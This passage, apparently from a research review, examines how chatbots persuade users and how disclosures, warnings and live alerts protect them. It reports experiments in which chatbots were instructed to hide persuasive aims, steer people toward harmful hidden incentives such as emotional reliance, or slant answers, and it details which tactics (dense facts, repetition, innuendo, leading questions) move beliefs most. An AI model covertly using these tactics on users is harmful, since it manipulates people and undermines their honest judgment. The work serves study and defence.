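Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels did not significantly reduce persuasion. The estimated reduction was 5.7 points, with a rough 95% interval from a 12-point reduction to a 1-point increase, so the label may have helped somewhat. The disclosed and concealed chats also took place about two weeks after the others, which makes this comparison a little weaker than one within a single randomized experiment. Other evidence suggests that people didn't take in the labels. After the debriefing, the share who kept their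 book instead of taking a dollar fell by about five points, and it fell just as much among people who had seen the labels all along.

### Does noticing protect people?

Werner and colleagues compared people who noticed the steering with people who didn't. The assistant changed choices in both groups, perhaps somewhat more among those who hadn't noticed. Across the whole sample, reversing the direction of the steering would have changed the choice of about 36% of people.

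Comparing people who noticed the steering with those who didn't can't show how noticing affects persuasion. Suppose that in the traffic experiment's affirmation group, the 240 people who reported steering moved 2 points and the other 160 moved 9.5, which gives the group's average of 5. This 7.5-point gap could exist even if noticing prevented no persuasion. The 240 may have included most of the people who already distrusted the charge, listened critically and would have moved only 2 points whether or not they noticed. Persuasion may also affect what people report, because someone who comes to agree with the chatbot may remember its arguments as good advice instead of steering. Or the chatbot may have pushed harder against people who resisted, which made its steering easier to notice. The same problems could also hide a protective effect, so that a simple comparison finds none.

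Randomly choosing which people to tell about the chatbot's aim avoids this, because they should be no more skeptical or attentive at the start than those who aren't told.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran such an experiment with 1,500 British adults in July 2026. Each person discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it with facts and had instructions not to reveal its goal. One group got no notice. A second saw a prominent label saying their partner was an AI, similar to what European Union law has required since August 2026. A third saw the same label plus the chatbot's aim, the position it would argue for, and its instructions, including the one to hide its aim. The researchers kept the notices out of the chatbot's input.

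Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice, 13.1 with the AI label, and 6.3 with intent disclosure. Nobody had a neutral conversation, so each figure may include some ordinary drift in opinion, but the differences between groups don't. After adjustment for starting attitudes, intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with no notice (95% interval 4.4 to 9.2). The AI label's estimated effect was 0.1 points, and the data ruled out an effect larger than about 2 points in either direction. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label added no new information.

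Some people who saw the intent disclosure didn't take it in, and only 79.1% recalled it. Comparing just these people with the AI-label group would bring the original problem back, because attentive people are likelier to remember a notice. The researchers instead divided the effect of showing the disclosure by the difference it made to recall:

**6.66 / (0.791 − 0.014) ≈ 8.6 points.**

This estimates the protection among people who recall the disclosure because they saw it. It assumes that the disclosure had no effect on people who later forgot it. If it made some of them more careful during the chat, 8.6 is too high.

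The experiment is relevant to concealed intent, but the chatbot argued openly and offered new facts, so the result doesn't show whether disclosure works better against repeated affirmation or against indirect suggestion. It also doesn't show which part of the disclosure mattered. Reading that a chatbot was instructed to hide its aim might put people off more than learning which position it was arguing for.

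### Why knowing the aim might help

Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's 1994 theory of **persuasion knowledge** holds that people learn over their lives how persuasion works and use this knowledge when they recognize an attempt. For example, a shopper who realizes that a friendly stranger is a salesperson starts to weigh the stranger's compliments differently. Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of **reactance** gives a more emotional explanation, in which people resist because they feel someone is threatening their freedom to decide.

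Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found more evidence that people recognized the persuasion and argued against it than that they got angry. Compared with the AI label alone, intent disclosure raised awareness of persuasion by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale and mental counterarguing by 0.49. Anger rose by only 0.13, which wasn't statistically significant, and stayed near the bottom of the scale in every group. In the chats themselves, 15.5% of people with intent disclosure used a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", about twice the share in each of the other groups. The survey measured counterarguing after the final attitude rating, so it can't establish that counterarguing caused the smaller attitude shift.

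Persuasion knowledge theory suggests that disclosing a chatbot's aim should help less when the aim is already obvious. A chatbot that recommends the charge six times makes its aim fairly obvious, so on this view disclosure should weaken suggestion more than affirmation. But people who know that a chatbot favors the charge might still miss the slant in a description. Disclosure would then protect them better from affirmation, where they can see what to discount. Only a test that tries each technique with and without disclosure can show which prediction is right.

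### Warnings and live alerts

A warning can reduce persuasion without revealing a particular chatbot's aim. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that language models sometimes have motives beyond accuracy, that developers or others can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this kind of warning reduced belief change by an estimated 48.1% (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%).

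The effect sounds larger as a percentage than in points. Averaged over both experiments, the warning reduced belief change by 2.1 points, while people without a warning changed their beliefs by 8.4 points. These figures would suggest a reduction closer to a quarter, although the averages weight the experiments differently.

One experiment also tested a warning that named the direction in which the model would argue. This warning reduced belief change by 3.5 points and the general warning reduced it by 3.2, which was not a significant difference. Naming the direction apparently added little, perhaps because users can tell within a few messages which way a chatbot is arguing when it argues openly. Naming it might add more when the chatbot uses indirect suggestion.

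Trust in AI didn't fall significantly after the warning. But every chatbot in these experiments was trying to persuade, so the results can't show whether warned users would also resist balanced advice. A general warning is true of any chatbot, so a tester can also show it to a group talking to a neutral chatbot and measure how many false alarms it causes.

Smith and colleagues tested an interface, DISARM, that highlights a manipulative phrase in the chatbot's reply during the conversation, names the tactic and explains the hidden incentive it may serve. In an experiment with 488 people, beliefs moved 15.3 points toward a harmful hidden incentive without the interface and 3.3 points with it. The researchers had told the chatbot to back off when users resisted, so some of this difference may have arisen because the chatbot pushed less hard, as well as because users resisted more.

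Even when the manipulation was visible, people questioned the chatbot's motives or told it to stop manipulating them in only 4.6% of their messages. They disputed its claims in 28.4% and did not push back in 40.5%. A tester who searched transcripts for accusations of manipulation would therefore badly undercount the people who had noticed it.

DISARM chose which tactics to highlight using the plan the chatbot recorded before each reply. When the researchers had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, its agreement with human coders was close to chance, with kappas from 0.01 to 0.11. The coders' agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49. The experiment therefore shows what nearly ideal alerts can do, and an interface that had to detect manipulation in someone else's chatbot would probably do worse.

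Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested alerts from a fallible detector. When a separate model suspected manipulation, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked, named the type of manipulation, and invited the user to reflect. Without the dog, people followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time. The rate was 53.7% with an alert they could dismiss, 63.0% when they had to write a response to each alert, and about 60% when they chatted after an explanation of the manipulative patterns. With only 30 people per group, the experiment shows that the dismissable alert worked better than no alert, but not that it worked better than the other two approaches.

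In one decision in the experiment, the chatbot's behavior closely resembled indirect suggestion. It described one hotel warmly in two or three sentences and the other in a single plain sentence, although the favored hotel cost more and had lower ratings. Half of the people without alerts chose the favored hotel, compared with 13% of those with dismissable alerts.

The alerts changed people's choices but did not detectably increase how often they noticed manipulation. People with dismissable alerts flagged 4.3% of the manipulative messages, compared with 3.7% for people without alerts, and both groups later gave similar ratings of how far manipulative patterns had been present. The alerts may have worked without making people consciously aware of manipulation. Or people may have seen no reason to flag a message that an alert had already marked, in which case the flag count understates how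 much they noticed.

The detector was also wrong fairly often. On average, it gave each person in the dismissable-alert group about four alerts on messages that the researchers had scripted as neutral, roughly a third of all the alerts. Frequent alerts might simply have made people distrust everything the chatbot recommended. Some choices in the conversations followed neutral messages, and a tester could use choices like these to check whether people with alerts had also stopped taking good advice.

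## How repeated affirmation changes belief

When a chatbot says six times that the city should introduce the traffic charge, the last five statements add no new information. They may still change the user's mind, because people tend to judge a statement as truer if they have encountered it before. But repeating a point can also make a speaker sound pushy and lead listeners to resist. The evidence that repetition increases belief comes mostly from studies of trivia, and the evidence that it causes resistance comes from studies of advertising and other persuasive messages, so neither applies directly to chatbots.

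### The truth effect

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave people 60 statements and asked whether each was true and how sure they were. The statements were plausible but obscure, such as the true claim that lithium is the lightest metal and the false claim that the capybara is the largest marsupial. Participants rated statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session and others only once. Participants rated the repeated statements as truer as the sessions went on, whether or not they were true, while ratings of the others didn't change. This result is about repetition alone, since nobody argued for the statements or had a hidden aim.

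*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) combined 51 studies and separated two ways of measuring how repetition affects belief. One compares a statement's rating at the second encounter with its rating at the first, and the other compares repeated statements with new ones in the same session. The average effect was 0.39 standard deviations by the first method and 0.53 by the second, according to *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026). That paper's own analysis covers 182 studies and 31,184 participants. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and after correction for this the estimated effect was 0.37 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.44).

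Knowing the facts doesn't fully protect people from the effect of repetition. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) cites work by Fazio and colleagues in which repetition made false statements seem truer even when they contradicted what participants knew, such as the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal. Reviewers disagree about absurd statements. Hassan and Barber cite an experiment in which the effect extended to highly implausible claims, while Ye and colleagues conclude that repetition doesn't reliably make extremely implausible ones seem truer.

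In the analysis by Ye and colleagues, general warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. But when people first saw a statement with a sign that it was false, they later judged the repeated statement slightly less true than new ones.

The usual explanation is **fluency**, the ease with which people process information. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth because the two often go together in everyday life. Statements also seem truer in an easy-to-read font, even without repetition, which supports this explanation. The truth effect can reverse when participants learn to associate ease with falsehood.

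A newer account, **referential theory**, puts more weight on memory. Each repetition strengthens the links between the ideas in a statement, and people judge a statement truer when its parts fit together well. The two accounts are compatible, since stronger links may make the statement easier to process. Both predict that a paraphrase can work as a repetition. In the analysis by Ye and colleagues, the effect size was 0.63 for reworded statements and 0.36 for exact repeats. The difference wasn't significant after adjustment for other features of the studies, and only 16 of the 366 effect sizes came from reworded statements. Still, a chatbot that varies its wording probably keeps most of the effect of repetition.

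### How the gain shrinks

Most experiments on the truth effect use three repetitions or fewer, but a chatbot can easily repeat its claim in every reply. Hassan and Barber tested more repetitions, showing participants trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. Participants first rated how interesting each statement was. A week later, they rated the truth of these statements and new ones on a scale from 1 to 6.

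| Times shown a week earlier | Average truth rating, first experiment | Average truth rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, a single showing raised the average rating by 0.62. The next eight showings added 0.52, or about 0.07 each, and the 18 after that added only 0.09 in total. Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of exposure adds about the same amount. A logarithmic curve fits the ratings better than a straight line, but the first showing seems to have raised them even more than such a curve would predict.

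The samples were small, with 51 people in the first experiment and 57 in the second, so the minor variations in the table probably mean little. Participants spent about an hour reading unrelated facts, and Hassan and Barber suggest that boredom may have enlarged the effect, since repetition has less effect on people who think harder about a statement. A user deciding whether to support a charge they will have to pay is likely to think harder than someone reading unrelated facts.

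Repetitions may also have a larger effect when they are spread over time than when they are close together, according to preliminary results that Hassan and Barber mention from their laboratory. If that holds for chatbots, the sleep coach that recommends supplement A every evening could be more persuasive than an assistant that recommends it six times in ten minutes.

### A starting rating may hide the effect

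Persuasion tests normally ask people to rate the claim before the conversation, and this rating may weaken the truth effect. In the analysis by Ye and colleagues, the effect was 0.42 when participants did an unrelated task at the first exposure, such as rating how interesting a statement was, but 0.10, with an interval that included zero, when they judged its truth. People who have already judged a statement may draw on what they know about it, or remember their answer, instead of relying on how familiar it feels.

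Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in an experiment with 1,000 people. Participants rated statements for truth, interest, sentiment or importance, and later rated them again, sometimes on a different scale. Truth ratings rose when participants had first rated the statements for interest, sentiment or importance, but not when they had first rated them for truth.

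The starting rating causes a second problem because, like questions during the conversation, it can expose the neutral group to the claim. The first encounter brings the largest gain, so the neutral group may already have received much of the truth effect. Subtracting that group's change then removes this part from the score. A standard persuasion test could therefore show little effect from repetition, even if repetition noticeably affects users who haven't rated the claim first.

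To check for this, the tester can skip the starting rating for a random half of each group and compare only final ratings. Random assignment should make the groups similar at the start, but this comparison is noisier. In the traffic experiment, where the standard deviation is 30 for ratings and 20 for changes in rating, it needs about 2.25 times as many people for the same precision. A follow-up may also help, because Ye and colleagues report that the protection an initial truth judgment provides seems to disappear after about two days.

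### From trivia to contested opinions

*A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* lists kinds of content besides trivia that show the truth effect, including opinions, moral judgments, product claims and fake news. But there is much less evidence on opinions. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.31 (interval 0.12 to 0.49) across 12 effect sizes for unverifiable statements, a category that mixes opinions with meaningless sentences. The average for news headlines was 0.17. Hassan and Barber cite a study in which repetition made fake headlines from the 2016 US election more believable, even to people whose politics the headlines contradicted.

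Judging a statement true also differs from supporting a policy. In the experiment by Griffin and colleagues, repetition raised ratings of truth but not of interest, sentiment or importance. A user might believe more firmly that the charge would cut traffic and still oppose it because of the cost. Testers should therefore ask about factual claims and policy support separately, and shouldn't assume that stronger belief in the claims means stronger support for the policy.

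Repetition may also turn people against the speaker. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system. The statement that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations appeared one, three, five or seven times. A statistical model of the answers suggested that repetition had two opposing effects. It made the statement more believable, but it also lowered belief by making readers trust the speaker less and see the interview as an attempt to persuade them.

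This situation is much closer to a chatbot pressing a recommendation than a list of trivia is, because one speaker with a stake in the claim repeats it in a single sitting. The experiment varied only the number of repetitions, so its evidence about trust and resistance depends on the model's assumptions, not on random assignment. If the account is right, the same number of repetitions might raise belief when users take a chatbot for a neutral adviser and lower it when they know the chatbot is selling something.

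Advertisers call the later stage of this process **wear-out**, when further repetition has no effect or a negative one. In a meta-analysis cited by Hassan and Barber, attitudes improved over roughly the first 10 exposures to an advertisement and declined after that. Ten is not a reliable safe limit for chatbots, because people may tire sooner of a recommendation in an answer they asked for than of an advertisement they may see while doing something else.

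### One voice that sounds like many

Repetition can also change what people believe about other people's opinions. *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which 177 students read comments from a focus group of New Jersey homeowners about preserving open space. The students then estimated how many of the state's homeowners favored preservation. The average estimate was 57% among students who read one comment, 66% among those who read three similar comments by the same person, and 72% among those who read the same three comments attributed to three different people.

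Weaver and colleagues calculate that one person repeating an opinion was, on average, 90% as influential as three people each expressing it. This figure seems to compare the ratings themselves, and by that standard even Jim's single comment was 79% as influential as three people in this experiment. Jim's repetition raised ratings above the single-comment level by about 59% as much as adding two more people did, which is still a lot given that the reader already knew his opinion.

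Jim's comments differed in wording and slightly in their reasons, so another of the experiments is better evidence about the effect of repetition alone. Students read an email from a member of an invented Belgian political party who wanted a more moderate policy on reproductive rights. Some saw the same email three times on the page, as if the software had copied it. They estimated that 44% of party members shared the view, while students who saw it once estimated 38%. The difference remained among those who correctly reported that the copies were identical and came from one person.

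Knowing the group kept repetition from changing people's estimates of its opinion, but only briefly. When the speaker was a US Republican, repetition didn't change students' estimates of the party's opinion, which most of them presumably knew. In a further experiment, Princeton students judged how many fellow students wanted the university to open professional schools, an idea unpopular on campus. Repetition had no significant effect on estimates made immediately, but it raised estimates from 3.55 to 4.37 on a seven-point scale after students had spent about five minutes reading an unrelated article. The opinion apparently still felt familiar to them, but they had lost track of why.

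These estimates concern other people's views, and a user's own view may not change with them. Weaver and colleagues describe a 1981 experiment by Harkins and Petty in which a student gave either one or three arguments for compulsory comprehensive exams. Three arguments persuaded readers no more than one did. Weaver and colleagues suspect that readers discounted the repetition because they already knew their fellow students opposed the exams.

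In the traffic experiment, the tester could add a question after the final belief rating, such as "What percentage of residents do you think support the charge?" A chatbot might leave a user's own support at 40 while convincing them that most of their neighbors disagree. The belief rating would not measure that change, which could affect whether the user speaks up at a public meeting.

### What persuasive chatbots have shown

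*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted seven turns on average. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points further than reading a 200-word message it had written, an advantage of 41%. For GPT-4.5, the advantage was 3.60 points, or 52%. A conversation gives a model more chances to repeat itself, but also more chances to add facts and answer objections, so these figures don't show how much repetition contributed.

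The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight persuasion strategies. Models told to provide facts and evidence had a persuasive effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two well-known techniques did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and personal experience. Strategies that put more checkable facts into a conversation were generally more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per additional fact.

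When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

In a later comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities found that AI systems were 4.6 points more persuasive than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points more persuasive than professional canvassers. They then slowed the AI to the debaters' pace and limited its replies to about 55 words, down from 294. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and the AI's lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Slowing and shortening the replies changed more than the number of claims, but participants' ratings also suggest that the lost information mattered. Ratings of argument strength and of how much people had learned fell by nearly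 12 points on a 100-point scale, about twice as much as ratings of enjoyment.

In a statistical model that included both the number of words and the number of claims, the number of claims predicted persuasion better. Forceful wording didn't explain the AI's lead either. The AI used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for such words didn't shrink its advantage. This is weak evidence that a model gains little by changing "A is the better choice" to "A is definitely the better choice".

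In the earlier British experiments, more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the comparison with experts, researchers contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months and found that the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

These results make it unlikely that bare repetition explains most of chatbots' persuasive effect. "The city should introduce the charge" contains no checkable fact, so repeating it doesn't increase the number of checkable facts, which is the best predictor of persuasion. If replies have a fixed length, each repetition also takes space the model could have used for a fact.

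Repetition may still persuade people despite these results. The models were arguing for an assigned position and may have restated it about equally often under every strategy, in which case comparing strategies couldn't detect the effect of repetition. Hackenburg and colleagues also can't say why the number of claims matters. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular listener, or people may treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If the last explanation is right, a model could become more persuasive by wording one argument six ways, as long as listeners count it as six. Testers should therefore count a repeated fact once when they measure information, and record the repetitions separately.

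None of the experiments on human users described so far randomly varied how often a chatbot restated its claim. The trivia results give a rough idea of how large such an experiment would have to be. In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, seeing a statement five or seven times instead of once raised its rating by 0.22 on a 1–6 scale, or about 4 points on a 0–100 scale. The effect on a contested policy may well be half that, or negative if people feel pressured. Detecting a two-point difference takes about 1,600 people per group, so a test with 400 per group could easily miss a real effect.

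Simulated users can't fill this gap. Griffin and colleagues found that GPT-3 reproduced the human pattern, but *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested four newer models and found a different result for each. Each model scrolled through five simulated social media feeds that all contained the same statement, then rated that statement and three new ones. Gemma-3-4b rated the repeated statements as truer. Qwen2.5-7B rated them higher on every scale, including interest and importance. Llama-3.1-8B rated them as slightly truer but lower on other scales, and GPT-5-nano did not rate them as truer.

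### Validation by a chatbot

In validation, the chatbot repeats something the user already believes. Experiments on the truth effect mostly use statements that few participants will know instead. If each encounter adds less familiarity than the one before, a user who has favored the traffic charge for years should gain very little from hearing six more times that it is a good idea.

Agreement also gives the user a second opinion. When a chatbot that seems well informed says "You're right", a user can reasonably become a little more confident. But if the chatbot would have agreed as readily with the opposite view, its agreement is not evidence, and most users have no way of knowing this. They may also treat each repetition of the agreement as new evidence.

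Research on the truth effect offers an indirect hint that agreement adds to the effect of repetition. In the analysis by Ye and colleagues, the effect was 0.70 when a statement first appeared with a sign that it was true, and 0.43 without one. The difference wasn't significant under one of their alternative assumptions about missing data. The signs were cues such as labels or feedback from experimenters, and people may treat these quite differently from a friendly chatbot's approval.

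Validation could make users overestimate how many other people agree with them, as Jim's repeated comments did for the students. Someone who hears every evening that their grievance against a colleague is justified might conclude that anyone would agree. The Princeton result suggests that they may eventually come to believe this even if they know otherwise at first.

When real chatbots agree with a user, they usually give reasons that suit that user. The experiment in which users of sycophantic AI grew more confident varied which information they received, so it doesn't show the effect of agreement alone. Persuasion closely follows the number of facts given, so these reasons could account for much of the change that people attribute to flattery.

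A tester could separate the two by recruiting people who already have an opinion on the traffic charge and assigning them to four groups. The chatbot stays neutral, agrees once, agrees in every reply without giving reasons, or agrees in every reply with a new reason each time. Comparing the second and third groups shows the effect of repeating the agreement, and comparing the third and fourth shows the effect of the reasons.

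The tester should measure **attitude extremity**, the distance between a rating and the midpoint of the scale. The average rating is a poor score for this test because a chatbot that validates everyone pushes supporters and opponents in opposite directions. If a supporter goes from 80 to 86 and an opponent from 20 to 14, the average stays at 50, but extremity rises from 30 to 36 for both people. As with other ratings, the tester subtracts the change in the neutral group. Anyone who crosses the midpoint should be reported separately, since a move from 45 to 55 leaves extremity unchanged. The ends of the scale limit this score too, so the test also needs the confidence rating and the strengthening count.

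## How indirect suggestion changes belief

A chatbot can promote the traffic charge without saying that the city should introduce it. It might describe the benefits in more detail than the costs, ask questions that take the benefits for granted, hint that something is wrong with the charge's opponents, or lay out the facts without stating the conclusion. Psychologists studied all of these methods before chatbots existed, and in their best experiments they changed only the wording of a message. Most experiments with language models have changed several things at once, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of suggestion itself.

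### Framing and leading questions

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One program would certainly save 200 people. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Of the students who read the outcomes described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain program. Other students read the same outcomes described as deaths, so the certain program meant that 400 people would die, and only 22% chose it.

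The frame changed which program most students chose, although nobody recommended either one. But the students had no earlier opinion about an imaginary disease. A frame probably has much less influence on someone who has argued about road pricing for years.

Leading questions can affect what people remember. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 45 students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars had been going. The average estimate was about 41 miles per hour among students asked about cars that "smashed" into each other and about 32 among those asked about cars that "contacted" each other. Students who weren't sure may simply have taken the verb as a clue.

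In a second experiment, 150 students watched one film. Loftus and Palmer asked a third of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, asked another third the same question with "hit", and didn't ask the rest about speed. A week later, they asked all the students whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the 50 students in the "smashed" group said they had seen some, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group without a speed question.

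In a study of eyewitness memory, the verb in a question about a car crash changed answers to a different question a week later. A leading question can therefore affect beliefs that it doesn't mention. If a chatbot discussing a congestion charge asks "What would you do with the time you'll save?", the user may come to believe that the charge would cut traffic while their support for it stays the same. The tester should ask about the assumption as well as the charge. A good comparison question for the neutral group is "Do you think the charge would save you time?", which raises the same subject without assuming the answer.

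A chatbot can also ask questions that lead people to find arguments for themselves. In *Testing Theories of Political Persuasion Using AI*, Argyle (2025) used GPT-4 to test several ways of changing Americans' views on immigration and school education. One version asked reflective questions intended to help people convince themselves, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026). A check of the messages found the same core facts and claims in every group. Attitudes moved by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points on average, and the interactive versions did little better than a single generic message.

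Because the claims were the same, this is fairly good evidence that phrasing an argument as questions adds little to its effect, but it isn't evidence about leaving the claim out. Similarly, in the large British experiments, models told to use deep canvassing, which relies partly on sympathetic questions, persuaded people less than models simply told to be persuasive.

### Innuendo

Innuendo raises a damaging possibility without asserting it. In *Incrimination Through Innuendo*, Daniel Wegner and colleagues (1981) showed people newspaper headlines about unfamiliar political candidates and asked for their impressions of the candidates. Some headlines made an accusation, such as "Bob Talbert Linked With Mafia". Others turned the accusation into a question, denied it, or reported something harmless. Compared with the harmless headlines, the questions worsened people's impressions almost as much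 as the accusations did, and even the denials worsened them somewhat.

This experiment nearly isolates the effect of explicitness, because the accusation and the question use almost the same words. The question had a slightly weaker effect. But the readers knew nothing else about the candidates, so a single headline could account for most of their impression.

Another of the experiments varied the newspaper's credibility. An accusation had much less effect when it came from a disreputable paper, but the source mattered less when the headline was only a question. Perhaps readers discount a claim according to how much they trust its source, and a question gives them no claim to discount. If the same is true of chatbots, telling users that a chatbot is biased should protect them better against repeated affirmation than against innuendo. That would support the second prediction about disclosure,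 that users discount what they can see.

In the traffic experiment, the chatbot might ask, "Has anyone looked into who is paying for the campaign against the charge?" A coder who counts statements of the target claim or false statements would find neither in this question. The readers who judge which side a transcript favors would be more likely to notice the suggestion.

### Leaving the conclusion to the reader

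To test whether a conclusion persuades more when listeners reach it themselves, researchers since the 1950s have given people the same message with and without its final conclusion. Carl Hovland and Wallace Mandell (1952) did this with a recorded talk about devaluing a currency. The net shift of opinion in the intended direction was more than twice as large when the speaker stated the conclusion. Many people believe the opposite, and Reboul's theory about unstated messages gives a reason to expect it.

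Daniel O'Keefe's 1997 meta-analysis, *Standpoint Explicitness and Persuasive Effect*, combined experiments that compared messages with stated and implied conclusions. On average, messages that stated their conclusion were more persuasive, contrary to the popular belief that indirect suggestion works better. The effect was small, with a correlation of about 0.1, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations. *Pushback in a Haystack* found something similar for chatbots that correct false statements. Among English and German speakers, explicit refutation worked better than indirect pushback.

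Alan Sawyer and Daniel Howard (1991) found that advertisements without a conclusion worked better on people who had a personal reason to care about the product. Someone who would have to pay the traffic charge has such a reason, so O'Keefe's average may not apply to them.

One likely cause of the average result is that some listeners never reach the intended conclusion. Suppose that 60% of the suggestion group in the traffic experiment work out that the facts favor the charge, and that each of them moves 5 points more than they would have after a neutral conversation. If the other 40% are unaffected, the persuasive effect is

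**0.60 × 5 = 3 points.**

Everyone in the affirmation group hears the conclusion, and affirmation has an effect of 4 points. Suggestion would then have a stronger effect than affirmation among people who understand the conclusion, but a weaker effect overall.

It is better to check this by randomly varying how much work the conclusion takes. Comparing participants who drew the conclusion with those who didn't won't work, because people who already lean toward the charge will see the point more easily. One version of the chatbot could give both the fall in traffic and the time a typical driver would save, and another only the fall in traffic, leaving users to work out the rest. If fewer people draw the conclusion in the second version but those who do are more convinced by it, the two effects may cancel out in the average.

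### AI summaries of history

A language model can slant an entire answer even though a single sentence from it may look harmless. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether such a slant changes readers' views. They randomly assigned 1,912 Americans to read one of four kinds of summary about two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. One group read Wikipedia text. The others read summaries by GPT-4o, which was asked to write as a historian and teacher, from a liberal perspective, or from a conservative one. The researchers describe all the AI summaries as factually accurate.

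Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default result has attracted interest because nobody had asked GPT-4o to take a side. The text was slanted, but there was no concealed intent by the definition used here. Further analysis by Shu and colleagues indicated that GPT-4o also wrote liberal-leaning summaries of many similar events, even when it wasn't told to act as a historian.

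But this is also the least certain of the three results. Wikipedia and GPT-4o differ in style, choice of detail and political slant, and any of these could affect readers. When the researchers analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they couldn't detect an effect of the default summaries in any group. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a Bayesian analysis, which can weigh evidence for the absence of an effect, gave moderate evidence that there was none.

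Comparing the liberal and conservative summaries avoids most of these problems, because the same model wrote both about the same events. Average opinions differed by 0.31 points, or about 8 points on a 0–100 scale, which is a considerable effect for two short texts. Liberal summaries moved readers of every political leaning by similar amounts, while conservative summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instruction may have conflicted with the model's own leaning and produced less convincing text.

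The experiment shows that a slant in model-written text can change opinions without false facts. It can't show how much of the change came from implication, since a model told to take a political perspective may also choose different facts or state some judgments openly. A tester could find out by having coders remove every openly stated judgment from the summaries, then rerunning the comparison.

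Everyday chatbot answers also contain some political slant. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit by Princeton researchers just before the midterm elections. They had 160 American ChatGPT users ask the same election questions in their own accounts, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges from different companies rated the slant of each answer. Answers leaned toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations more with memory on than with it off.

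The judges found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasized, since sources and tone did not differ substantially. These results are preliminary, and the audit did not measure how the answers affected readers. They do suggest that when chatbots slant political answers, they do so almost entirely by suggestion. Because the slant favors the user's own side, it may mainly make people more confident in what they already think, if it affects them at all. A strengthening count could detect this effect, but a count of people who changed sides would not.

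### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

Shen and colleagues tested steering in conversations about everyday problems. Each hidden incentive had a harmful and a prosocial version. One harmful version had the chatbot encourage emotional reliance on itself and play down offline support, while the prosocial version had it encourage support from other people. Other incentives concerned overwork, privacy, spending and political or social values.

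The table shows the average change in belief for each of the six groups, in points on a 0–100 scale. For the groups with an incentive, a positive number means that belief moved in the direction of that incentive.

| Incentive | Generic replies | Personalized replies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.70 | 10.38 |
| Prosocial | −2.77 | −0.36 |
| None | 3.45 | −0.50 |

Personalizing the replies made no significant difference. The harmful incentives clearly worked, but the combined figure for all four groups with an incentive is doubtful. Shen and colleagues report 5.83 points, against 1.44 for the control groups. The four group averages in the table have a mean of only about 4.2, and the groups were similar in size. Ignoring the minus signs on the prosocial results gives 5.8. An average of 4.2 also fits the 3.3 points they report for all conversations together. If 4.2 is correct, the overall persuasive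 effect was about 2.8 points instead of 4.39.

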